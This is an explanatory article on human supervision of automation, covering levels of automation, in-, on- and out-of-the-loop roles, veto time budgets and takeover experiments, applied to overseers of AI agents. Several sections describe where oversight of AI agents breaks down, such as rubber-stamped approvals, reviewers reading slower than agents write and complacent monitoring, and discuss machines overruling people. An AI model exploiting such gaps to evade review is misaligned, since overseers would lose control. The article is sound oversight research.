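# Human supervision of automation: in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, and what the research predicts for overseers of AI agents

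## Supervisory control and the three positions in the loop

In supervisory control, an automated system does a task while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when needed. Airline pilots work this way when the autopilot flies, and so do operators in power plant control rooms. Human factors researchers, who study how people and equipment fit together, have examined such arrangements since the 1960s. Much of their research concerns how fast and how well a supervisor can step in when something goes wrong, which is hardest when the machine acts faster than a person can. People who supervise AI agents, programs that write software or answer letters on someone's behalf, now face the same problem.

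The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. Each result feeds into the next action, and engineers call this cycle a control loop. A person who steers a car by hand is part of such a loop. The driver sees the car drift, corrects it, and checks the correction. Under supervisory control, a computer runs the loop with its own sensors and motors, while the person sets the conditions at the start and adjusts them occasionally.

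*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, traces the term "supervisory control" to an analogy with a boss and staff. The boss gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. A supervisor of machines likewise sees and acts only through the computer. The work becomes intermittent instead of continuous, and relies more on thought than on perception and movement. In a complex system, the supervisor cannot follow every event at once and might be unable to weigh all the relevant facts even with full access to them. The supervisor therefore depends heavily on whoever decided what the display shows.

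### Where the idea came from

Supervisory control grew out of remote handling. In the 1940s, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory developed mechanical arms that let an operator outside a sealed "hot cell" handle radioactive material inside it. Electrical links later replaced the arms' cables, and closed-circuit television replaced the cell's window, so the operator could work from any distance.

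A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, so an operator on Earth sees every movement of a remote-controlled arm there after a delay. In laboratory experiments, people who worked with a delay moved the arm a little, stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, and moved again. They could finish the job this way, but the time it took grew in proportion to the number of waits. William Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer at the remote site that could make limited decisions of its own while people supervised it from a distance.

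Sheridan recalls in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that, even without any delay, supervisory control also let a remote arm react faster than a distant operator could, which was sometimes necessary to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object. Human slowness was therefore one of the reasons for supervisory control from the start. This is awkward because the supervisor must catch the machine's mistakes at a task they were too slow to do themselves.

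One example is SUPERMAN, a manipulator system that T. L. Brooks was building at MIT in the late 1970s. To unscrew a nut, the operator guided the remote arm to it once, pressed a button to record the position, and entered a short program to grip the nut, turn the hand half a turn and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the program eased the arm back, let go and tried again. The operator could stop the program with a button or take over by pulling on the control arm. At takeover, the control arm and the remote arm were in different positions, and someone or something had to realign them before manual work could resume.

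### The five functions of a supervisor

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop report defines them for industrial processes.

- **Plan:** decide what the computer should control and when to shut it down.
- **Teach** (the workshop's word is "instruct"): program that plan into the computer.
- **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and make small adjustments while it continues, as when an operator nudges a target temperature.
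- **Intervene:** break into the automatic loop, to stop one task and start another or to handle an emergency by hand.
- **Learn:** draw from experience whatever will improve the next plan.

A supervisor's feedback loops run at different speeds. They alternate between watching and adjusting at short intervals, take longer to return to giving new instructions after an intervention, and take longer still to apply what they have learned to planning.

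An intervention can be small, as when an elevator operator sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. The division of labour in a nuclear plant is more elaborate. When something is extremely abnormal, electronics trigger the primary safeguards, such as the insertion of control rods, and the operators take the follow-up actions. The operators manage less threatening failures entirely themselves. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists six functions, with diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. Adding diagnosis is sensible because a supervisor who has noticed trouble still needs time to work out what it is.

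An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools to search files, run programs or send messages, for example. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Secretary Agent" that manages correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines minor requests and passes on whatever needs her attention, handling dozens of items an hour. Many agents stop before certain actions and show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that these prompts blur the line between user and overseer. The person who wants the job done must also judge whether each step is safe.

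Sheridan's list fits an agent's run fairly well. In Baum and colleagues' account, the research leader plans and teaches before the run, when she writes the agent's instructions and limits. She monitors and intervenes during the run, and learns afterwards, when she inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions. They argue that the fit breaks down at monitoring, because reading every message before it goes out would bring back the work she wanted the agent to save her. This argument is strongest where checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the task, as with a delicate letter. It is much weaker for a meeting time, which she can check at a glance.

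Baum and colleagues also point out that Sheridan had in mind physical systems with a clear ground truth. In such a system, a supervisor can check whether a nut is off its bolt. But two competent people may disagree about whether a refusal was the right letter to send to a journalist, and a supervisor may not recognise an error even while looking at it.

### The scale and the stages of automation

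*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, divided automation into ten levels according to how much the machine does before a person has a say. These levels became the field's standard scale. Most researchers now cite the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The right-hand column below applies it to an email agent.

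| Level | What the computer does | An email agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person reads and answers everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Offers three short replies |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Drafts one reply |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | Sends the draft once the person clicks "approve" |
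| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | Sends the draft after two minutes unless the person cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Sends the reply, then reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Sends the reply and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | Sends the reply and reports only what its own rules pick out |
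| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | Sends the reply, with no report and no means of control |

Most disputes about supervision concern levels 5, 6 and 7. At level 5, the system acts only if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, so the length of that window is a design choice. At level 7, the system tells the person only after it has acted, which may be soon enough to correct a misfiled message but is too late to stop one sent to a newspaper. Researchers have compared levels 5 and 6 in experiments, under the names management by consent and management by exception.

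Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split the task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. An email agent might collect and rank messages with no human involvement, propose replies at level 4, and send them only at level 5. Calling this agent "level 5" would hide the fact that it has already determined which messages its owner sees. Researchers therefore use the term "degree of automation" for how much of the work the machine does across all four stages.

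Critics point out that a single scale from 1 to 10 can represent only systems in which more automation means less human control, and some systems offer plenty of both. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. The scale is still useful for describing who may do what, and when, but it does not measure how well people perform at any level.

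### In, on and out of the loop

A less detailed set of terms has spread well beyond engineering. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act until the person approves or contributes, and *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop or override it.

Suppose the research leader's agent has drafted an answer to a journalist. If she is in the loop, the agent can't send the draft until she approves it, so the journalist waits if she goes to lunch. If she is on the loop, the agent sends the draft after two minutes unless she cancels, so if she goes to lunch, the draft goes out whether or not it is good. If the agent may send the draft at once, she is *out of the loop* for that answer and can apologise for it afterwards but not prevent it.

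Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two positions by their causal role. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process produces no output without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is a switch, because the process finishes by default unless the person intervenes, and the person can prevent or change the result. The move from gate to switch is a single step on the ten-level scale, from level 5 to level 6, but Baum and Laux regard it as a change in kind. The lunch example supports their view, since the person's absence only delays the work at level 5 but lets an error through at level 6.

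Baum and Laux's test ignores how carefully a person thinks, so a compulsory signature is a gate even if the signer never reads the page. They conclude that an approver who rubber-stamps provides no oversight, and they reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop who have the preparation and the real capacity to monitor and intervene. This part of the scheme is a stipulation and isn't based on any measurement of performance. An approver who reads every draft and rejects the bad ones prevents harm whether or not her work is called oversight. Baum and Laux allow one person to be both in the loop and on the loop, but they warn that the two roles can conflict because an approver is part of the process she is supposed to judge.

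Definitions of "in the loop" vary. *Beyond Levels of Automation*, a paper on cooperation between people and machines, reserves the term for people who are actively engaged and in direct control of the system. By that definition, someone who clicks "approve" on finished drafts would hardly count as in the loop.

"Out of the loop" causes more confusion because it has two origins. One is the debate on autonomous weapons, where Baum and Laux note that the human's position directly affects whether a use of force is lawful. In that debate the phrase describes authority. It means that no person can intervene in time, either because the designers provided no way to do so or because the action ends too soon.

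The phrase also has a history in aviation and driving, where it describes a state of mind. A driver who is able and allowed to brake can still be out of the loop after losing track of what the car is doing. Such a driver lacks situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Mitchell and colleagues connect its loss to the shift from active participant to passive recipient of information. They also connect it to the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which people who have only been watching automation perform more slowly and less well when they must take over. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, found that researchers used the phrase widely without agreeing on how to define or measure it, and set out to supply a common definition. Two older driving studies that both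 report drivers "out of the loop" may therefore have measured different things.

An overseer can lose either the power to intervene or awareness of what the system is doing while keeping the other. The research leader may have two minutes to veto each message but, after an afternoon of letting them pass, no longer know what the agent has promised to whom. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi may see a cyclist but have no way to brake. A longer veto window does little for the research leader if she uses the time for other work, and a better display doesn't give the passenger a way to stop the car.

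The on-the-loop position has two forms, which differ in timing. Baum and Laux call supervision synchronous when the person can intervene before an output takes effect, and asynchronous when the person reviews past behaviour and corrects the system's future behaviour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of asynchronous review. Eight university tutors read logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. Wrong explanations reached students long before a tutor saw them, and the assistant was updated with the tutors' collected feedback only once in three months.

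In Baum and Laux's remaining mode, anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits and conditions before a run and can revise them after it. One car can combine several of these arrangements. In their example, the car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, so the driver is a gate for lane changes. It picks its own route around traffic, but the driver can override that choice. It also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver can influence the braking only by setting beforehand how readily the brakes respond, perhaps within a range fixed by law.

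## How much time a supervisor needs and how much the machine leaves

A person can intervene in an automated process only if they can respond within the time budget. This budget runs from the first sign of trouble to the point when it is too late to intervene.

A supervisor's time budget depends on the consequences of an error as well as on the machine's speed. The research leader can move a misfiled message back a week later, so she has plenty of time to correct that error however fast the agent files. If the agent holds each outgoing reply for ten seconds, she has ten seconds to stop a bad one.

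### The stages of a response

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a method in 2022 for estimating how likely operators are to fail at a task. It divides the response into detecting a cue, understanding it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. When several teams share the work, they can also fail to coordinate. The total response time must include any delay between the operator's action and its effect on the machine. The values below are rough orders of magnitude.

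| Stage | A quick case | A slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A quarter of a second, for an expected signal in plain view | Minutes or never, for one line in a long log |
| Understanding | Under a second, for a familiar alarm with one meaning | Minutes, for a fault with several possible causes |
| Deciding | Half a second, between two practised responses | Minutes, if the person must weigh consequences or ask a colleague |
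| Acting | About a second, to click a button | Tens of seconds, to find the right window and type a command |
| Taking effect | A fraction of a second, to cancel a queued email | Three or four seconds, for a car to stop from 100 km/h |

Simple reaction time, which psychologists measure by asking people to press a button when a light comes on, is about a quarter of a second. That measure leaves out nearly everything that makes supervision slow, because the person already knows what the light means and what to do.

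Training and good displays can bring a real response fairly close to that minimum. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes pilots whose engine fails during the takeoff roll. They have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to abort and start slowing the aircraft. When a collision-avoidance system issues a climb instruction, it has already diagnosed the problem and chosen the action, and pilots have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre.

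Unfamiliar faults take far longer. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a classic method in the nuclear industry, adds ten minutes to the estimated diagnosis time for a second abnormal event, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Simulation and Non Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* (2014).

### The chance of a veto in time

People's response times vary, so it isn't enough to check that the average is shorter than the budget. Call the response time T and the time budget W. For a supervisor who can veto an action,

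P(successful veto) = P(noticing) × P(T < W).

The first factor accounts for people who never notice the problem. The second is the chance that someone who does notice will finish responding in time.

Calculating the second factor requires a distribution for T. Response times tend to bunch near a typical value, with a long tail of slow ones, so we use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of T follows a bell curve. We assume a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, which puts about two-thirds of responses between 0.55 and 1.8 times the median. We also assume that W is 10 seconds and that the supervisor is certain to notice.

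A supervisor who is watching the screen might have a median response time of 5 seconds. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the chance of success is

P(T < 10) = Φ(ln(10/5) / 0.6) = Φ(1.16) ≈ 88%.

A supervisor who was doing something else might have a median of 30 seconds:

P(T < 10) = Φ(ln(10/30) / 0.6) = Φ(−1.83) ≈ 3%.

Both supervisors have the same button and the same ten seconds to press it. The designer would have to extend the window to a minute to give the second supervisor the first one's 88% chance of success, and to two minutes to give her a 99% chance. But if she notices only half of the bad drafts, she stops only about half of them even with two minutes. If the machine takes two seconds to carry out a stop command, the watching supervisor has only eight seconds to respond, and the chance of success falls from 88% to 78%.

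These medians and the spread are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula works; researchers have measured takeover times mostly in driving. The lognormal shape has long been used in nuclear safety, but Idaho National Laboratory notes that an older method's lognormal diagnosis curves rested entirely on expert consensus, and repeats an earlier description of them as "highly speculative". A later method, Human Cognitive Reliability, used data from simulator experiments in the 1980s. It estimates separate times for recognising a problem, diagnosing it and recovering from it, and adjusts each for experience, stress and the quality of the display.

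The NRC method calculates the overall probability of error as 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), where Pt is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available, and Pc is the chance of failure for any other reason. The chance of success is therefore (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), a product of two factors, as in the veto formula. Pc includes misunderstanding the situation and choosing the wrong response, as well as failing to notice. If the watching supervisor misjudges one draft in five, the 88% drops to 70%.

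Multiplying the two factors assumes that hurrying does not cause mistakes, which is doubtful. Idaho National Laboratory criticises older methods for treating time pressure and stress as separate influences when time pressure clearly raises stress. The veto formula is therefore probably too optimistic when the supervisor has little time.

Safety analysts have often used a single number for the time required, such as the mean or the 95th percentile. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024) warns that this can hide the risk from differences between crews and between plant conditions. The two supervisors above differ so much that a single median for both would not be accurate for either.

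### What waiting for approval costs

If an agent must wait for approval, the reviewer has no fixed deadline, but a slow review delays the work. Suppose an agent takes 5 seconds for each step and then waits 20 seconds while a person reviews it. The agent is idle 80% of the time, and a job of 100 steps takes about 42 minutes, compared with about 8 without review.

A faster agent saves little time. If the agent took 2.5 seconds per step, the whole job would finish only 10% sooner, because the reviewer would still need 20 seconds per step. At the agent's original speed, reviewing only one step in ten would cut its idle share to 29%. The user can save much more time by reviewing less than by buying a faster agent, and the temptation to review less grows as agents speed up.

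The 5 seconds is realistic for a typical step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The median time per step was 4.9 seconds for the model to generate output and 0.1 seconds for the tools it called to run. The averages were much higher, at 11.5 and 16.8 seconds, because some tools ran for minutes or hours. Total job time depends on the averages, so a 20-second review of every step would leave these agents idle for about 41% of a long job, which is well below 80% but still substantial.

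Judging by the same logs, these developers rarely took time to approve individual commands. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues could compare how long a command ran with how long the agent waited for its result. The difference, which would include any wait for a person's approval, had a median of 0.13 seconds and was no more than 0.24 seconds in nine calls out of ten. Nobody can read and approve a command in a quarter of a second, so at least nine in ten of these calls must have gone ahead without a separate human decision.

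Zhu and colleagues aim to make such systems run efficiently, so they count approval as an overhead and recommend automatic approval with little delay. That makes sense for speed, but they did not measure how many harmful commands a human reviewer would have caught.

Developers keep their agents waiting, mostly between tasks. Waiting for the person's next message took up 92.3% of total session time, or 64.3% when Zhu and colleagues capped each wait at an hour. Much of this time came from sessions left open, and the median wait was 1.4 minutes. Developers also wait for their agents. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who run several coding agents at once and found that idle time while one agent worked prompted them to start others. This raises the question of how many machines one person can keep working, a number known as fan-out.

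### Writing speed and reading speed

A reviewer who wants to follow a coding agent's work has to read what it writes. Long and colleagues put agents' writing speed at 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second and an adult's reading speed at about 5.3. A token is a word or part of a word, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. The reading speed comes from Marc Brysbaert's 2019 estimate of 238 words a minute for silent reading of English non-fiction, converted to tokens. By these figures, agents write six to nine times faster than people read.

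The writing speeds are the medians for Codex and Claude Code in the *TraceLab* logs. Zhu and colleagues divided all the tokens in a step by the time from the latest input to the last output. Their count includes the model's reasoning, which the user cannot read. Reasoning made up about two-fifths of Codex's output, so its visible text may arrive at closer to 20 tokens a second, still almost four times reading speed. The time also includes the pause before the model begins to write. Once Codex had started, its median speed was about 61 tokens a second.

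An agent also stops writing while its tools run, which gives a reader time to catch up. But 238 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and a reviewer deciding whether code is safe will usually read more slowly. The ratio of six to nine is therefore only a rough guide to the gap between an agent and its reviewer.

The median step in the logs produced 214 tokens, which would take about 40 seconds to read if all of them were visible. The 20-second review in the worked example would cover about half of such a step. A reviewer could read only the commands that matter, but someone or something would first have to identify them correctly.

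### The case for letting the machine decide

A right to veto can't protect anyone when there is less time than any human needs to respond. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, has argued since the 1990s that the machine should sometimes have final authority in such cases. He disputes a principle of "human-centered automation" that the human operator must always have final authority.

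Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during takeoff. The standard rule is to abort below a speed called V1 and to continue at or above it, because an aircraft that tries to stop from that speed might run off the runway. Inagaki built a probability model in which the engine sensor can give a false alert, the pilot can misread the situation, and wrong or late decisions lead to different losses. The expected loss is lowest if the pilot has authority over the decision well below V1 and, when the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed, the computer has it very close to V1. Between those speeds, who should have authority depends on the circumstances.

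Another option is to help the pilot decide faster, but in Inagaki's experiments with Takae and Moray, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as letting authority pass to the computer did. The usual "engine failure" message means "abort" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under extreme time pressure. Inagaki proposed displaying "go" or "abort" directly.

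Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, extended the argument to cars. Suppose the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver does nothing. The computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. Both depend on the computer's recognising the danger and recognising that the driver has not reacted. A warning works only if the driver then responds as well, so

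P(warning prevents the accident) = P(computer is right about both) × P(driver responds).

Automatic braking removes the last factor, the driver's response. If the computer is right about both in 94% of dangerous cases and 70% of drivers respond in time (figures invented for illustration), a warning prevents 66% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. Braking can never do worse by this measure, because a warning works only if the computer is right and the driver also responds in time.

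But the computer may wrongly detect danger on a clear road, and Inagaki and Sheridan include this possibility in their model. A false alarm is equally likely whether the computer warns or brakes. A false warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, while needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision.

Their equations give the chance of success or error once a situation has arisen, but don't account for how often it arises. This matters because real emergencies are rare. Suppose one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and the computer detects nearly all of those moments but also mistakes one safe moment in 1,000 for a dangerous one. It will then brake needlessly about ten times for every time it brakes with good reason. Automatic braking is worth having only if the accidents it prevents outweigh the false stops, and comparing it with warnings cannot show whether they do.

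A computer can reduce its false alarms by waiting to collect more evidence. A computer that brakes a car by itself can wait until almost the last moment, but a warning has to come earlier, on weaker evidence, to leave the driver time to respond. Giving a person time to intervene can therefore make the alarms less accurate, which gives the person a reason to ignore them.

The case is weaker when the machine blocks something a person is trying to do. In Inagaki and Sheridan's second example, a driver starts to change lanes as a faster car approaches from behind. The computer can ignore the steering input for a while, or it can stiffen the wheel but let the driver override it by turning harder. Ignoring the input prevents more accidents if the computer has detected the danger correctly, but if it is wrong, the driver cannot override it to make a safe lane change.

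Drivers in simulator experiments by Inagaki and his colleagues accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept an absolute block on lane changes. The experimenters assumed a computer that made no errors, so even the braking result applies only to a machine that is always right. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine act when they have failed to, but may resist when it stops them from doing something they want to do. They favour letting the driver take back authority where possible, though this helps only if enough time remains.

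Other researchers object to giving the machine final authority, on grounds of responsibility. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that people must keep the power to reject or change an AI system's output in crucial choices, above all where lives are at stake. In their view, control is no longer meaningful if algorithms overrule human adjustments. Yet they also describe human control as the ability to make informed choices within an adequate time. A pilot with one second left may have formal authority but too little time to make an informed choice. Inagaki and Sheridan say it may be unfair to blame such a person for an accident just because the rules put them in charge.

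Designers can at least give the person the first chance to act. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot of an impending collision with the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does not intervene. Otherwise, it takes control and performs the manoeuvre. The machine makes the final decision, but only for a narrow task and only after the pilot has failed to respond.

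However, giving the computer authority to take over adds to operators' work if they must constantly check whether it is about to do so wrongly. Inagaki's argument is therefore strongest for a specific action that engineers can test thoroughly, in a situation that sensors can recognise reliably. It gives much less support to letting an AI agent overrule its user in general, because the agent might misunderstand the goal as well as the situation.

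### Time rules in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers also had to decide which safety actions to leave to control room staff. The NRC's *Item B-17* records that in 1978, existing plants relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. After a loss of coolant, staff at some plants had to switch the emergency cooling from one mode to another by hand, and the time they had depended on the size of the pipe break. The regulator wanted a time criterion for such actions and a decision on whether some had to be automatic.

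The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) allows plant designers to count on an operator action in their safety analysis only if the operator has at least a specified minimum time to perform it. Otherwise, they must provide automatic protection or redesign the system. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, describes the 1984 criteria as simple rules for early design work, with deliberately cautious time margins. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), also covers how plants should calculate, validate and track the times they rely on.

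Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors, in *Early initiation of safety systems*, that safety systems should keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes after the first indication that it needs protection, without relying on any operator action. Operators may act sooner, but designers cannot make the plant's safety depend on it.

Half an hour is much longer than the ten seconds in the veto example, but the same formula shows why it is not excessive. Suppose a crew needs a median of 10 minutes to diagnose a fault and respond, with the same spread of 0.6. Even if the crew always noticed the fault and chose the right action, it would miss a 30-minute deadline about 3% of the time, which is a high failure rate for an accident that could damage a reactor.

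The rule works partly because engineers can calculate how quickly a reactor will approach a dangerous state and can time crews in simulators. They also know in advance what the automatic system should do, such as insert the control rods or start the emergency cooling. No single automatic response works in every case for an email agent, because holding back a doubtful message is safe if it can wait but harmful if it is an urgent warning.

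## Laboratory experiments on taking over after automation fails

A rule that gives a crew 30 minutes to act protects a plant only if the crew can still run it by hand. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) doubted that people who mostly watch a machine keep that ability. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over in the cases it can't handle. The operator must then do the hardest part of the work without the routine practice that used to prepare them for it.

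Bainbridge described how an experienced operator who moves a process to a new level makes few adjustments and the process settles quickly, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. In her account, skill fades without use, so someone who has watched automation for long enough becomes inexperienced again, and then has to take over just when something is wrong. This loss takes months or years, so researchers can learn more about it from the records of working pilots than from experiments.

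Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who must take over in a hurry doesn't have that time and has to make decisions with very little information.

Bainbridge held that monitoring is hard too, because nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace this watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more information, the person can't check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. For failures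 that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted automatic protection. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not exist.

*Ironies of Automation* presents hypotheses without experiments, but several are easy to test. If Bainbridge was right, people who have been watching automation do a task should recover from a failure more slowly than people who have been doing the task themselves, and should often miss the failure altogether.

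### Recovering from a failure

Endsley and Kiris tested the first of these predictions in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice, until the system failed. Automation slowed their decisions after the failure, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness, though this does not establish that one caused the other. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. Their results made intermediate levels of automation look attractive, because they keep the person thinking.

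*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an experiment in which 30 students eliminated coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Students were rewarded for each box they eliminated and penalised for each one that got through, and there were always too many to eliminate them all. The experimenters divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and shared these roles between student and computer in ten ways, from fully manual to fully automatic.

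Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation stopped three times, at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next, a common way to measure situation awareness.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), the full account of the experiment, reports that people gained most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it worked. When it failed, they recovered worse because they had been taken out of that role. The slow recoveries occurred at two of the ten levels of automation, both of which let students queue up targets in advance. Kaber and Endsley think planning ahead drew the students' attention away from what was happening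 on the screen.

Unlike in the 1995 experiment, students understood the situation better when the computer made the selection or shared in it, apparently because they had less to do. At one level of automation, "automated decision making", they understood the situation better but recovered slowly. A person can therefore score well on an awareness test and still be slow to take over, so such a test is a poor substitute for measuring the takeover itself.

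Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task closer to control-room work. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, where valves could leak, jam or block and sensors could fail. One group diagnosed and managed these faults without help. A second group received a diagnosis from an automated aid, and a third also received a list of actions to carry out. For the fourth, the aid also carried out the actions once the student confirmed them.

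All three aids improved students' performance while the aids were working. When students had to return to manual control, only those who had used the most automated aid had trouble. Students who had received advice but carried it out themselves could still manage without it. This agrees with Endsley and Kaber's finding about implementation and suggests that acting on a recommendation by hand may preserve much of what a person needs to take over.

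An earlier experiment with nearly the same task found the reverse. By Manzey and colleagues' account, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that gave advice with one that acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it. People with the second aid did better after a complete breakdown, seemingly because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues warn that the fixed veto period put the groups under different time pressure, and that practice effects made the comparison less clear. Even so, the experiment suggests that performance after a breakdown depends on what people do with the time automation frees, as well as on how much is automated.

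*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent estimate of the delay. In the experiment, 204 students directed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions and had to prevent conflicts, in which aircraft pass too close to each other. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft to a new altitude. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether they would conflict and act. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six without warning.

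Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a missed conflict, but the two groups resolved about the same share of these conflicts. The delay did little harm in this task, but it would outlast a ten-second veto window. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they can't say whether its loss caused the delay. Practice could also explain the delay, because students with the highlighting version had to resolve every conflict by hand, while the others did so only when the automation failed.

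Returning an automated task to a person does not always harm performance. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) automated one of three simulated flight tasks for ten minutes at a time and then returned it to the participant. They found no lasting drop in performance, though with only six people in each group they could have missed a small one. The schedule also matters, because these participants went back to manual work at regular intervals, while an operator whose automation fails first has to notice that they need to take over.

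### Noticing the failure

Research on noticing rare events is older than research on automation. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed targets late in their watch. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. In a two-hour watch, they missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second half hour, and only slightly more after that. This fall in detection is called the vigilance decrement. A 1995 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) by Judi See and colleagues found that watchers become less able to tell signals from background, and that the size of this decline depends on the type of signal and the pace of events.

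Bainbridge relied on Mackworth's work when she called sustained monitoring humanly impossible, but his results were less drastic. His volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end of two hours. That rate would be tolerable for a supervisor who gets several chances to notice a fault, but not for one who must catch a single event.

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had no other task and no machine doing the job for them, supervisors usually have other work and a machine that is nearly always right. Parasuraman and colleagues recreated the supervisors' conditions in a second experiment. Twenty-four adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed an aircraft's fuel, while a computer monitored four gauges and was supposed to correct any that went out of range. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute period. The computer always caught 14 of them for some participants,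 always caught nine for others, and alternated between 14 and nine from one period to the next for the rest. Participants had to catch whatever the computer missed.

People whose automation varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the automation missed. People whose automation was constant did not differ significantly from them in the first ten minutes, but did much worse after that, and the gap grew. Whether the constant reliability was high or low made no clear difference. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automatic correction. The constant group improved but never caught up. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as evidence of complacency. They reasoned that people who use unchanging automation decide early how good it is and stop testing that judgment.

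*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) covers 40 participants, and the difference began at about 20 minutes. In a control where watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The poor performance appeared when other work competed for attention, so it did not come from boredom or from gauges that were hard to read.

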